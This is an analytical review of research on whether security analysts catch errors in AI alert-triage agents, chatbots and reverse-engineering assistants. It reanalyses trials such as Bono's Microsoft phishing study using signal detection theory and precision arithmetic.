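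Opinions about reliability were much worse, with 55 of 58 negative. Posters seem to have responded by limiting what the AI may do. They most often described it as an aid during an investigation. Some let it analyse alerts first and propose actions for a person to approve. One team let it assess frequent, low-impact alerts and passed only the unusual ones to a person. Only five posts described handing whole classes of routine work to the AI. In one, a self-described security chief said the system could isolate computers and disable accounts without a person's approval.

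Of the posts about AI tools already in use, 28% mentioned scripts and database queries, 26% mentioned reports, and 18% mentioned triage and incident response. Nath and colleagues suggest that people adopt AI first for tasks they can control and verify easily. An analyst can test a script on sample data but has no similarly quick way to check a verdict that nothing happened.

The researchers could not confirm that the posters had the jobs they claimed, and Reddit users may be unusually interested in new technology. Public funders in the US, South Korea and Germany supported the study.

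### Which checks reveal which errors

Analysts can check an AI's answer in several ways, each suited to a different kind of mistake. No field study has compared them, so the last two columns are based on how each check works.

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the raw logs or network traffic | A verdict that relies on the alert's name, or a misread event | Activity that the logs never recorded |
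| Open the cited source | An invented source or a misquoted result | A real source that is irrelevant or out of date |
| Run the query again | An invented result, or a search of the wrong address or time | A query that asks the wrong question |
| Ask the AI where a detail came from | A detail that appears in no source | A detail for which the AI also invents a source |
| Restart the investigation | An error that varies from one run to the next | An error that the model repeats |
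| Ask a colleague | Missing local knowledge or poor judgement | A mistake that both people would make |

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes an early test of the Companion on eight tickets, which the researchers worked on themselves. Raw data settled one case, an alert for SQL injection, which is an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. The Companion classified the traffic as malicious based on the alert's signature and warnings from VirusTotal, a service that collects results from many security scanners. It recommended isolating the host and blocking the sender.

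The researcher on the ticket then told the Companion to examine the actual traffic. The request was for an ordinary image whose filename contained "Reverse", which is also the name of a database function. The Companion changed its verdict to a likely false positive. Opening the VirusTotal page would not have revealed the error, because the page would have confirmed the Companion's evidence.

Analysts can catch an invented detail with a different check, which is to ask where it came from. During the later deployment, the Companion listed a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any of its lookups. The address resembled the kind the alert was about, and nothing in the report made it stand out. The analyst discovered the fabrication by asking for its source. The researchers recorded no other fabrication in the 108 tickets, but they did not commission an independent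 check of the reports' accuracy.

Analysts restarted the Companion's investigation on 14 tickets, trying different instructions on nine and a different model on one. Some may have wanted a better layout rather than a second opinion. Restarting also does little about missing information. Repeated investigations of the Cloudflare alerts would not have revealed what students normally do on the campus network.

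An engineer told Thurner and colleagues that experienced co-workers review the AI's output and cross-check it by hand. An analyst described a "four-eyes" rule that requires at least two people to approve a new response procedure before the team uses it.

The manager who worried about skipped reviews also described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night look like theft, and checking the logs would only confirm that they took place, but someone who knows the backup schedule can explain them at once.

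## How accurate are reviewers without AI advice?

Working without AI, analysts at one European SOC classified 83% of real alerts correctly. In an older experiment, none of 30 hired developers found all seven known flaws in a small web application. Reviewers' unaided accuracy roughly limits what human review of AI findings can achieve, because a reviewer who cannot tell whether a case is malicious has no sound basis for overruling a wrong AI verdict.

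A reviewer's unaided accuracy can differ from their catch rate, the share of the AI's errors they catch. Suppose an analyst judges 100 alerts and gets 90% of the 80 easy ones right but only half of the 20 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 82%. If the AI makes all its errors on the hard alerts, this analyst would catch only half of them, even without being influenced by the AI. The catch rate could also be higher than 82% if the AI makes mistakes that people find obvious, such as citing a function that does not exist. The best baseline is therefore a comparison group without AI advice, which Bono's Microsoft trial had. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments that did not involve AI.

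### Finding flaws in code

The 30 developers manually reviewed the code of a content management system, which is software for running a website. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including SQL injection. Finifter's *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities* describes the reviewers' overall effectiveness as low, with significant variation between them. Neither experience nor education correlated with how well a reviewer did. The experiment was published in 2013, but the task of reading unfamiliar code for these flaws has changed little since.

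Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the apparent difference in skill may therefore reflect how willing they were to report doubtful findings. That would matter for reviewing AI findings, because the reviewer's main job there is to separate real reports from false ones.

Developers miss fewer flaws when someone tells them that one is present. Braz and colleagues tested this in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), an online experiment with 146 participants. Improper input validation means that a program accepts data without checking that it is safe to use. Participants first reviewed code with this flaw. The researchers then told those who had missed it that the code contained a vulnerability, and a significant portion found it on the second attempt. Developers also detected the flaw more easily when the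 code made a possible attack visible.

Even so, 60 of the 146 participants (41%) did not find the vulnerability after the warning. The benefit of the warning is also hard to measure, because everyone who received it was reading the code for a second time, and some might have found the flaw without it. The researchers did not test false warnings, so the experiment does not measure how many developers would report a nonexistent vulnerability if an AI report wrongly claimed there was one.

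Flaws also get past reviewers in projects that require a review of every change. Chromium OS, the open-source operating system behind Google's Chromebooks, is one such project. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared its reviews that identified a security defect with those that let one through. The comparison can suggest why reviewers miss flaws, but it cannot show what share they miss, because the researchers chose how many reviews of each kind to include.

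### Judging real alerts

The 83% figure comes from *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), a study partly funded by the toolmaker Hilti. In April 2025, 12 full-time analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases from their own SOC's recent alerts, deciding whether each alarm was true or false and writing down why. They had their usual tools and data, but could not use AI or talk to each other.

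| Case | Status in the study | Correct verdicts out of 12 | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from developers | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated data packets from a Wi-Fi device | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
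| Malicious script, quarantined | Real | 10 | 4 |

The analysts gave 60 correct verdicts out of 72 (83%). Of the other 12, three were blank and nine were wrong, including four that dismissed a real threat. The 83% is less impressive than it looks, because an analyst who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67%.

Only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts came with a correct explanation, according to the published total (the results by case add up to 23). Moosmann and colleagues conclude that analysts often relied on intuition, but the standard for explanations was strict. Writing "This is suspicious" or repeating the alert's name did not count. The researchers acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly, and most participants said they had too little time.

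An analyst who knows what normal traffic looks like can reject a false alarm by intuition. Checking an AI's written report this way is harder, because the reviewer also has to notice when a correct verdict is based on a wrong reason. If the report goes to a customer or into the incident record, someone may later act on that reason.

Many participants blamed "missing information" for their difficulties, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or in the company's database of its own computers, and they had failed to find it in time. One participant with more than ten years in IT wrote some of the weakest explanations, while another who rated their own SOC ability as low wrote several good ones. In a study of 12 people, these two cases are little more than anecdotes, but they agree with Finifter's result on experience. They also cast doubt on the view of some of Thurner's interviewees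 that only experts can reliably spot the AI's mistakes. Knowing the particular network may matter more than seniority. In a 2015 experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, such knowledge improved decisions about alerts more than general security expertise did.

Reviewers scored higher in an earlier, smaller study by Kersten and colleagues. Four practitioners judged ten alerts each and got 36 of the 40 right, as Moosmann and colleagues report. The practitioners took a median of ten minutes per alert while thinking aloud, about twice the time available per case in the 2025 exercise. Kersten's team attributed all but one of the errors to differences between the experiment and the analysts' normal working conditions.

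### The effect of more false alarms

The base rate affects an analyst's precision just as it affects an AI's. Layman and Roden (2023) measured the effect in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. In autumn 2019 they recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, through computing courses, mailing lists and the university's IT security office, and analysed results from 51.

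Each simulated alarm concerned "impossible travel", such as one account logging in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. An attacker might have the password, or the user might be on a VPN, which can make a connection appear to come from another place. Participants either escalated each alarm to a senior analyst or dismissed it, and they could consult a short guide before deciding. One group saw 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false.

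| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| Precision of escalated alarms (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Real alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Real alarms escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The higher share of false alarms can explain most of the fall in precision, even if participants' judgement was no worse. On average, people in the 50% group escalated 78% of the real alarms. To be right 75% of the time overall, they must have escalated about 28% of the false ones. Someone who applied the same rates to the 86% group's 7 real and 43 false alarms would escalate about 5.5 real alarms and 12 false ones, for a precision of 31%. That group's median was 33%. Layman and Roden suggest other causes that may also have contributed, including a wish not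 to let any threat through, which one participant described.

The 86% group also took about 40% longer. Its members may have become more careful because so many alarms were false, or false alarms may take longer to check than real ones. Layman and Roden did not compare the times for false and real alarms, and say that more analysis is needed.

In the experiment, the mean share of real alarms that participants caught fell by nine percentage points, but the change was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of no effect, given the size of the drop and the fact that each person in the 86% group had only seven real alarms to catch. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found that people became worse at detecting malicious emails as these became rarer, though Layman and Roden note that the effect appeared only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

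In a 2012 experiment, Dutt and colleagues tested whether seeing few real threats harms judgement itself. They trained one group on alarms of which 52% were real and another on alarms of which 12% were real, then tested both at the same rate, 32%, to make the comparison fair. The group trained on more real threats caught more threats in the test and raised fewer false alarms. Analysts who mostly see harmless alerts may therefore have too few chances to learn what an attack looks like.

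### Checking a claim instead of searching for a flaw

Reviewers of AI findings have an easier search than the developers in the code-review experiments, because the report usually names the function and describes the problem. Reviewers can also make a mistake other than overlooking a real flaw, which is to accept a reported flaw that does not exist. The share of flaws the developers found therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of AI errors a reviewer would catch.

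The alert studies are closer to reviewing AI findings, because an alarm from a traditional tool is already a claim that the analyst has to accept or reject. The same precision arithmetic applies to AI alarms, so a better filter can raise the precision of what analysts escalate even if the analysts don't improve. But a traditional alarm is mostly a rule name and some data. A language model adds an argument for its verdict, which could direct the analyst to the right evidence or persuade them of a wrong answer, and these experiments cannot show which happens more often.

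The code-review results apply fairly directly to flaws that the AI leaves out. When a report says that a program has no memory-safety vulnerabilities, a reviewer who doubts it has to search the code much as the hired developers did. Adding reviewers helps only to the extent that they miss different flaws. The developers had an advantage over this reviewer, because nobody had told them that the code was clean.

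### Who decides the correct answer?

Every accuracy figure above depends on a ground truth that people established, and experts disagree about what a false positive is. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), SOC analysts distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers", which are correct alarms about activity that the organisation has decided to ignore. In one case in the table, the tool correctly detected a vulnerability scan that the company had scheduled. Moosmann and colleagues counted this as a false positive, but Alahmadi's analysts would probably have called it a benign trigger. A survey that combines the two categories will report a much higher rate of false positives than one that separates them.

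Moosmann and colleagues list the Windows connectivity checks as a trivial false positive and score them that way, but in a footnote they write that the computer involved should never have produced such traffic and call the alarm true. If the footnote is right, the nine analysts marked correct were wrong, and the three marked wrong were correct. Changing this one label would lower the overall score from 60 to 54 out of 72, or from 83% to 75%.

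The list of known flaws in a program can also be incomplete. Sumana Harihareswara describes on her blog how the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, hired its first security engineer. Tim Starling audited a web application and found 12 vulnerabilities, then asked each candidate to find as many as possible. The successful candidate found 13, though Starling later said he could not confirm the exact numbers. A test scored strictly against his list would have counted the extra vulnerability as a false positive.

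Severity is harder still, because part of the answer is a matter of convention. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 people who use the CVSS scoring system for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) and asked them to assess common kinds of vulnerability. They were inconsistent on three of the questions that determine the score:

- **Attack Vector:** does the attacker need physical or local access, or can they attack over a network?
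- **User Interaction:** does someone other than the attacker have to do something?
- **Scope:** can the attack affect systems beyond the one that contains the flaw?

One of the vulnerability types was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. If the code is already on a page, one evaluator may count opening the page as user interaction, and another may consider it normal use. They may also disagree about whether the browser is a separate system from the website. The table applies the CVSS version 3.1 formula to a typical case, in which the attacker works over the internet, needs no account, and can read and change a limited amount of data.

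| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction required | 5.4 (Medium) | 6.1 (Medium) |
| No user interaction | 6.5 (Medium) | 7.2 (High) |

Two defensible differences of opinion are enough to move the same flaw from Medium to High. If the reference score is 5.4, an AI that answers 7.2 counts as wrong and a reviewer who accepts its rating counts as having missed an error, even though another expert could reasonably have set the reference at 7.2. The survey participants also disagreed about minor weaknesses, such as a server that reveals its software version, and some questioned whether CVSS suits such weaknesses. Participants spend an average of about five minutes on an assessment.

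Wrong labels distort catch rates more than they distort accuracy, because the AI's errors are usually a small share of all cases. In the earlier example of 100 emails, the reviewer corrected four of the AI's seven errors, or 57%. If the experts mislabeled three other emails that the AI and the reviewer both got right, the researchers would count ten AI errors, with four still corrected. They would report a catch rate of 40%, which is 17 percentage points too low.

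Label errors can also make review look better than it is. If two of the three uncorrected errors had also fooled the experts, they would not be counted, and the reviewer would appear to have caught four out of five errors, or 80%. Having several experts label each case independently reduces individual mistakes but does not help with an attack that deceives them all.

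## Do analysts catch the mistakes of an alert-triage agent?

In a randomised trial at Microsoft, security analysts who saw an AI agent's verdicts corrected half of the errors planted among them. A control group without the agent got two-thirds of such cases right. Most of the difference came from phishing emails that the agent had labelled harmless. Analysts who saw that label missed 46% of these attacks, compared with 17% for the control group. On harmless emails that the agent had labelled malicious, the two groups did about equally badly.

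### How the trial worked

Bono tested Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent with 167 security analysts from outside the company, whom he randomly assigned to three groups. The control group of 52 saw emails in random order, with no mention of AI. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a text file with its explanation. Their queue began with the five emails the agent had classified as malicious. The third group of 59 saw the emails in the same order as the second group but without verdicts, and did not know that an agent had sorted them.

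Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not, and could not change an answer later. The evidence for each email included a screenshot, the full text, a list of links, pictures of what the links opened, and safe copies of any attachments.

The agent had classified all 93 emails in Bono's collection correctly, so he had to create errors. He made ten false negatives and five false positives by reversing the agent's verdict and replacing its explanation with a generic one that fitted the email. Each queue contained one error of each kind, along with four attacks and 19 harmless emails that the agent had labelled correctly.

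Bono accurately told the second group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" verdicts in the queue were correct. Analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. Their pay ranged from $35 for an ordinary honest effort to $85 for the top tenth, depending on their combined ranking for speed and accuracy.

| Email | What the analyst did | Shown verdicts | Control |
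|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, agent said "malicious" | Correctly called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent said "malicious" | Wrongly called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, agent said "harmless" | Correctly called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Attack, agent said "harmless" | Wrongly called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

Among people who saw the verdicts, 26 of 56 missed attacks, compared with 9 of 52 among those who did not. Allowing for chance, seeing the verdict probably raised the miss rate by between 12 and 46 percentage points.

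### Worse judgement or a higher threshold?

A "harmless" verdict made analysts more likely to call an email harmless, whether or not it was. They might have become worse at telling attacks from ordinary mail, or started to demand more evidence before calling an email an attack. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between these two explanations.

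The theory assumes that each email gives the analyst an impression of how suspicious it is. Attacks tend to seem more suspicious than harmless emails, but the two ranges overlap. The analyst sets a threshold and calls everything above it malicious. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average attack and the average harmless email, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the analyst cannot tell attacks from harmless emails. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. An analyst with a negative c calls emails malicious on slight evidence, and one with a positive c needs stronger evidence.

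Two percentages are enough to estimate both. H is the share of attacks that the analyst calls malicious, and F is the share of harmless emails that the analyst calls malicious. The function z converts each percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The following calculation, which Bono did not publish, applies the formulas to his results for emails that the agent called harmless. It treats each group as a single analyst.

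| | Control | Shown verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks called malicious (H) | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless emails called malicious (F) | 35% | 14% |
| z(H) | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| z(F) | −0.39 | −1.08 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Criterion, c | −0.28 | 0.49 |

The threshold moved much more than the sensitivity. The change in threshold alone would have raised the share of missed attacks from 17% to 43%, close to the 46% that Bono observed. The change in sensitivity alone would have raised it to 19%. The drop in sensitivity is also small enough to be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 0.5 either way. The threshold shifted by 0.77, well beyond its margin of error of about 0.3.

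Pooling analysts who differ from one another can distort both estimates. The order of the emails may also have contributed to the shift. Analysts who saw the verdicts met the mislabelled attack in a run of 20 emails that were otherwise harmless, while the control group's emails were mixed. The third group had the sorted order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's published breakdown of errors leaves that group out.

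*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations that report only how often people are right or agree with an AI, because these measures do not show whether the system has changed how much evidence people require.

### Was it reasonable to trust the "harmless" verdicts?

Reviewers are sometimes right to change their threshold in response to an agent's verdict. If a fairly reliable agent calls an email harmless, it probably is, and a sensible reviewer should need more evidence to call it an attack. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) makes this point formally: a person with an automated aid does best to use one threshold when the aid raises an alarm and another when it does not.

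The best threshold depends on how common attacks are and on the value of each correct answer. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) expresses it as a likelihood ratio, β. This is how many times more likely the evidence must be for an attack than for a harmless email before the analyst should call it malicious. With Bono's scoring, the standard formula is:

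β = (harmless emails ÷ attacks) × (points for a harmless email ÷ points for an attack)

Among the emails that the agent called harmless, there were 19 harmless ones for each attack, and a correct answer on an attack earned four times as much as one on a harmless email. So β was 19 × 1/4, or 4.75. Dividing the natural logarithm of β by the sensitivity of 1.18 gives a criterion of about 1.3 on the earlier scale, well above the 0.49 that analysts used. Anyone who had followed the scoring perfectly would have missed about three-quarters of the attacks that the agent called harmless.

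Copying every verdict would have been even simpler, and it would have earned 35 of the 40 available points, because the agent was right about four attacks and 19 harmless emails. According to the percentages in the first table, the analysts who saw the verdicts averaged about 33 points and the control group about 29. Copying would also have been much faster, and speed counted towards pay. Bono had safeguards against bad-faith submissions, but the scoring gave analysts little reason to examine emails that the agent had cleared.

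Whether the analysts trusted the agent too much therefore depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Their threshold would be about right if a missed attack were 11 times as bad. Bono chose a ratio of four to one because missed attacks are much more harmful, but he did not derive it from actual losses. A company that considers one stolen password worse than 50 unnecessary investigations would want analysts to be far more suspicious than they were.

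The results also don't show whether this was automation bias, because Bono does not report which files analysts opened. Some may have accepted the agent's verdict without reading the email, while others may have read it, been unsure, and accepted the verdict anyway.

### Did analysts rubber-stamp the "malicious" verdicts?

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. This is literally true, since they rejected 46% of the wrong ones and 12% of the correct ones. Analysts at the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied also overruled some "malicious" verdicts.

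But Bono also relies on a comparison that is too imprecise to support the claim. Analysts who saw the verdicts wrongly confirmed 54% of the false alarms, while the control group called 48% of the same kinds of email malicious. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the six-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points. The verdicts might have made analysts anywhere from 13 points less likely to 25 points more likely to accept a false alarm.

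The agent's two kinds of wrong verdict may have influenced analysts to a similar degree. The wrong "harmless" verdict raised errors by 29 points and the wrong "malicious" verdict by six, but the 23-point gap has a margin of error of about 25 points, assuming an analyst's two errors are independent.

All of the false alarms also came from five emails, and a different five might have given a different result. The control group called these five malicious 48% of the time, compared with 35% for the other harmless emails, so they seem to have looked more suspicious than average.

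Bono's second argument is that analysts who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails. His table lists 2.8 seconds per malicious email for this group and 1.9 for the control group, but the unit must be minutes. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 minutes each add up to 50 minutes, which is close to the table's figure of 50.5 for the full queue.

The extra time may have little to do with the agent. Its "malicious" verdicts came first in the queue, when analysts were still learning how the task and the evidence folders worked, while the control group saw malicious emails throughout the session. People usually take longer over the first few items in an unfamiliar task, so some of the extra time would probably have appeared without any verdicts. The third group could also have helped to check this, but Bono's table of times does not include it.

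### Would real errors be easier to catch?

The planted errors could make analysts look better or worse than they would be at work. The agent had classified these emails correctly, so the attacks may have been easier to recognise. An agent's real errors are more likely to involve convincing forgeries or ambiguous messages, which would also fool more people.

On the other hand, Bono made sure no detail in a false explanation obviously conflicted with the email. Real explanations sometimes contain such conflicts. An analyst who reads that an email has no links, and then sees a link, has good reason to distrust the verdict.

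The analysts were also outsiders judging mail sent to Microsoft employees. They did not know which suppliers the company used or what its internal messages looked like, which may help explain why the control group called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious. Analysts with less than a year of experience caught eight to nine percentage points more attacks than the others, which Bono attributes to junior staff handling more phishing reports in their daily work.

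Bono removed 13 responses that scored below 40%, from all three groups, and says this did not change the overall findings. His employer, Microsoft, sells the agent and so has an interest in a favourable interpretation, although the paper also publishes the 46% figure, the least flattering result for the product's users.

### Should anyone review the "harmless" verdicts?

Bono argues for "resolve-benign", in which analysts review only the emails that the agent calls malicious. He reasons that reviewing the others takes a lot of time and adds little protection, because analysts mostly agree with the agent. The following table uses the percentages from his trial to estimate each arrangement's results on an average queue of five attacks and 20 harmless emails.

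| Arrangement | Attacks caught, out of 5 | Harmless emails called malicious, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Analyst reviews "malicious" verdicts only | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Analyst reviews every verdict | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Analyst without the agent | 4.1 | 7.1 |

Bono recommends the approach in the second row, which catches the fewest attacks. Analysts who reviewed the "malicious" verdicts removed about half a false alarm per queue but also dismissed about half a real attack. Reviewing the "harmless" verdicts recovered about half an attack per queue but added 2.7 false alarms. If the aim is to miss as few attacks as possible, the trial better supports reviewing the emails that Bono would leave out.

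His own recall figures also raise doubts. For an agent that catches 80% of attacks, he reports recall of 70% under the recommended arrangement and 79% for the control group. After adjusting for experience, he estimates the loss at four points and notes that it is not statistically significant. He concludes that the arrangement raises productivity without reducing protection. But his estimate of the loss has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the trial was too small to answer one of his stated research questions, whether recall would stay within about three points of the manual level.

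The stronger argument for skipping these emails is the time that review takes. At 1.8 minutes each, the 20 emails that the agent called harmless took 36 minutes to review, and analysts caught an average of 0.54 attacks, or one for every 67 minutes of work. If only one in 100 "harmless" verdicts were wrong, analysts would spend more than five hours per attack caught. Some organisations would accept that for mail sent to their finance department but not for newsletters sent to all staff.

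Bono's result also concerns people who can see the agent's verdict. The control group, which could not see it, caught 83% of the same kind of attack but raised many more false alarms. Showing the agent's answer first therefore probably makes human review of these emails less effective, but the trial does not show that such review is useless.

Skipping the "harmless" verdicts also limits what the agent can learn, because it refines its decisions using feedback from analysts. If they see only its "malicious" verdicts, their feedback will cover false alarms but rarely attacks the agent missed. Microsoft also describes a dashboard that shows how many incidents the agent has handled, how long triage took, and how many were true and false positives.

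The trial's best-known result also depends on people reviewing only what the agent flags. Microsoft advertised "6.5X more malicious alerts" when it announced the agent's general release. The paper's figure is 6.5 times as many attacks found per minute of analyst time, assuming that the agent makes no errors. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue. The factor falls to 3.1 if the agent is 80% accurate and 20% of the emails in the queue are malicious. Microsoft has since extended the product into the *Security Alert Triage Agent*, which also handles identity and cloud alerts. Its documentation cites controlled evaluations of the phishing agent, but Bono's trial did not include those additional types of alert.

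### Smaller experiments with chatbots

Other experiments have mostly measured whether people do better with AI. That doesn't show whether they catch its errors, because an AI that is usually right can raise people's average accuracy even if they accept every mistake it makes.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) at Australia's CSIRO did observe people receiving wrong advice. They gave 34 participants six emails to classify and 24 participants four samples of network traffic. None of the participants was a professional security analyst, and a few did both tasks. Participants judged half of the cases alone and half while chatting with a language model, which was Llama2-7B for the emails and the more capable GPT-4 for the traffic.

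| | Phishing emails | Network intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| AI responses that were correct | 79% | 56% |
| Inconclusive | 12% | 31% |
| Wrong | 9% | 13% |
| Recall, alone | 91% | 59% |
| Recall, with AI | 94% | 75% |
| Precision, alone | 73% | 73% |
| Precision, with AI | 77% | 78% |
| Wrong answers changed to match correct advice | 14 cases | 14 cases |
| Correct answers changed to match wrong advice | 3 cases | 5 cases |
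| Correct advice ignored | 8 cases | 6 cases |

Participants changed their minds for the better more often than for the worse. Tariq and colleagues do not report how many kept a correct answer after receiving wrong advice, so the study does not give a catch rate. The intrusion figures suggest that few did. GPT-4 was wrong in 13% of responses, which is about six or seven if each of the 48 sessions produced roughly one response, and participants abandoned a correct answer in five cases.

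In the phishing task, the odds that participants accepted a statement from the model were nearly five times as high when it was definite as when it was hedged, and participants tended to accept confident answers even when the answers were wrong. The researchers had instructed both models not to agree too readily with the user, after pilot tests in which agreeable models swayed people's decisions.

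The improvement on network traffic is hard to attribute to GPT-4. Everyone did that task first alone and then with the model, so practice may account for some of the gain. For the phishing task, the researchers varied the order, and the improvement was smaller.

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave the same six security tasks to two focus groups of master's students with a background in cybersecurity. The study had funding from Hilti. Eleven students worked without AI, and ten could use any language model they liked. The largest difference was on a legitimate message that looked like phishing, which 18% of the unaided group and 88% of the AI group classified correctly. Since 88% is not a possible share of ten people, some of the AI group presumably did not answer.

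The AI group did less well on one hard question. The correct defence was to share information about threats with other organisations, but several students with AI chose automated responses or decoy systems. Pekaric and colleagues suggest the models gave poor guidance on the finer differences between these strategies. However, the researchers did not plant errors or score the models' answers separately, so a student might have followed bad advice or misunderstood good advice. Their warning about automation bias is plausible, but the experiment did not measure that bias.

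### The 148-person study

The largest comparison after Bono's is *Beyond the Hype* (2025), which involved 148 people with varying experience of SOC work and incident response. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran it in July and August 2025 to test a product from Dropzone AI. It randomly assigned participants to investigate two alerts with or without the product. One alert concerned public access to files stored on Amazon's cloud service, and the other concerned failed logins to Microsoft Entra, which manages user accounts.

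An answer counted as accurate if the participant correctly decided whether the case needed further action. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that 97% of participants with the product were right about the first alert, compared with 68% of those without it. On the second alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. Participants with the product also finished the two alerts 45% and 61% faster. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 86% and 81% for participants without the product, but only the alliance's figures match its headline claim of a 22-to-29-point improvement.

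Neither the alliance's press release nor its article on the results mentions any error by the AI. If the product was right about both alerts, someone who simply copied its conclusions would have scored 100%, and the participants who got the answer wrong despite the product (3% on the first alert and 15% on the second) would have rejected or misread correct output. The improvement shows that people benefit from good advice, but we can't tell from it what they would do with bad advice.

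Virtualization Review interprets the results as evidence against over-reliance because both groups were about equally confident, at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale. But confidence can't show whether analysts over-relied on the agent, because an analyst who accepts a wrong verdict may feel just as sure as one who has checked a correct one.

Dropzone, a corporate member of the alliance, supported the project. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) states that the alliance's own analysts interpreted the data and that Dropzone had no influence on the content. After using the product, 94% of participants viewed AI in security more favourably. They based that opinion on two alerts, and the published results don't indicate that the AI was wrong about either.

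## Do analysts catch mistakes in AI-written code analysis and incident reports?

Three participants in an experiment on reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) reported a buffer overflow that a language model had invented. Each spent more than three times the average time on the function that supposedly contained it, so haste doesn't explain the mistake.

An explanation is harder to score than a phishing verdict. Suppose a draft incident report makes eight statements, two of them false, and leaves out one important fact. An editor who corrects one false statement and adds the missing fact has caught two of the three errors. To calculate that share, researchers need a list of every error in the draft and must check which ones remain in the edited version. Studies of AI explanations in security have mostly measured easier things, such as how fast people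 work or which text they prefer.

### Invented flaws in reverse engineering

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 self-described experts and 24 novices, mainly through personal and professional contacts, for the reverse-engineering experiment in *Decompiling the Synergy*. Each participant analysed two small programs, a server and an encrypted file manager, and had a language model available for one of them, chosen at random. They had to explain in writing how an attacker could read a secret file. Participants worked for a total of 109 hours and made 1,517 requests to models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google and US, French, Italian and EU public bodies funded the work.

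Two researchers gave each explanation up to eight points for correct observations, such as naming the encryption method. They then calculated an "understanding rate" by dividing the score by the time taken. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without the model and 0.07 with it. Basque and colleagues put the gain at about 98% before rounding. With the model, novices did not differ significantly from experts. Experts improved only marginally, and that change could be due to chance.

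Elsewhere in the paper, the novices' unaided rate is 0.06, which would make the gain much smaller. That figure probably combines work done with and without the model, because the average scores beside it match the averages for all the work.

A higher rate can come from speed as well as understanding. Someone who scores three points in 40 minutes has a higher rate than someone who scores four in 80. Points were also not deducted for false statements, although the eighth point required a fully correct solution. A novice could therefore double their rate and still submit a report with an invented vulnerability.

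The model saved the experts little time overall. They were more than twice as fast with it on four functions that contained well-known algorithms, but took at least three times as long on two functions with custom logic.

Participants used the model's vulnerability search only 34 times, about 2% of all requests. In three cases it reported a nonexistent buffer overflow, each in a different function of the server program, and the participant repeated the claim in the written explanation. About half of the 48 participants had the model for that program, so roughly one in eight of those with the model reported a nonexistent flaw, compared with none of those without it.

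These numbers do not give a catch rate, because Basque and colleagues do not report how many false claims other participants rejected. Participants rejected at least one, since an expert wrote that the model had wrongly reported a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. Participants criticised the vulnerability search more than any other feature.

The model's claim may not have caused all of the extra time the three participants spent, because they may have asked about functions they already found difficult. Similarly, people who used the vulnerability search more tended to understand the program less, but they may have used it more because they were already confused.

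Participants also could not test the supposed overflow with a proof of concept, because they could read the code but not run it or use a debugger.

Overall, misunderstandings were equally common with and without the model. Of the 96 explanations, 20 (21%) described the program wrongly at some point, ten in each condition. The model seems to have changed the kind of mistake more than the number. People working alone misread parts of the code, while three people with the model also described something that was not in the code.

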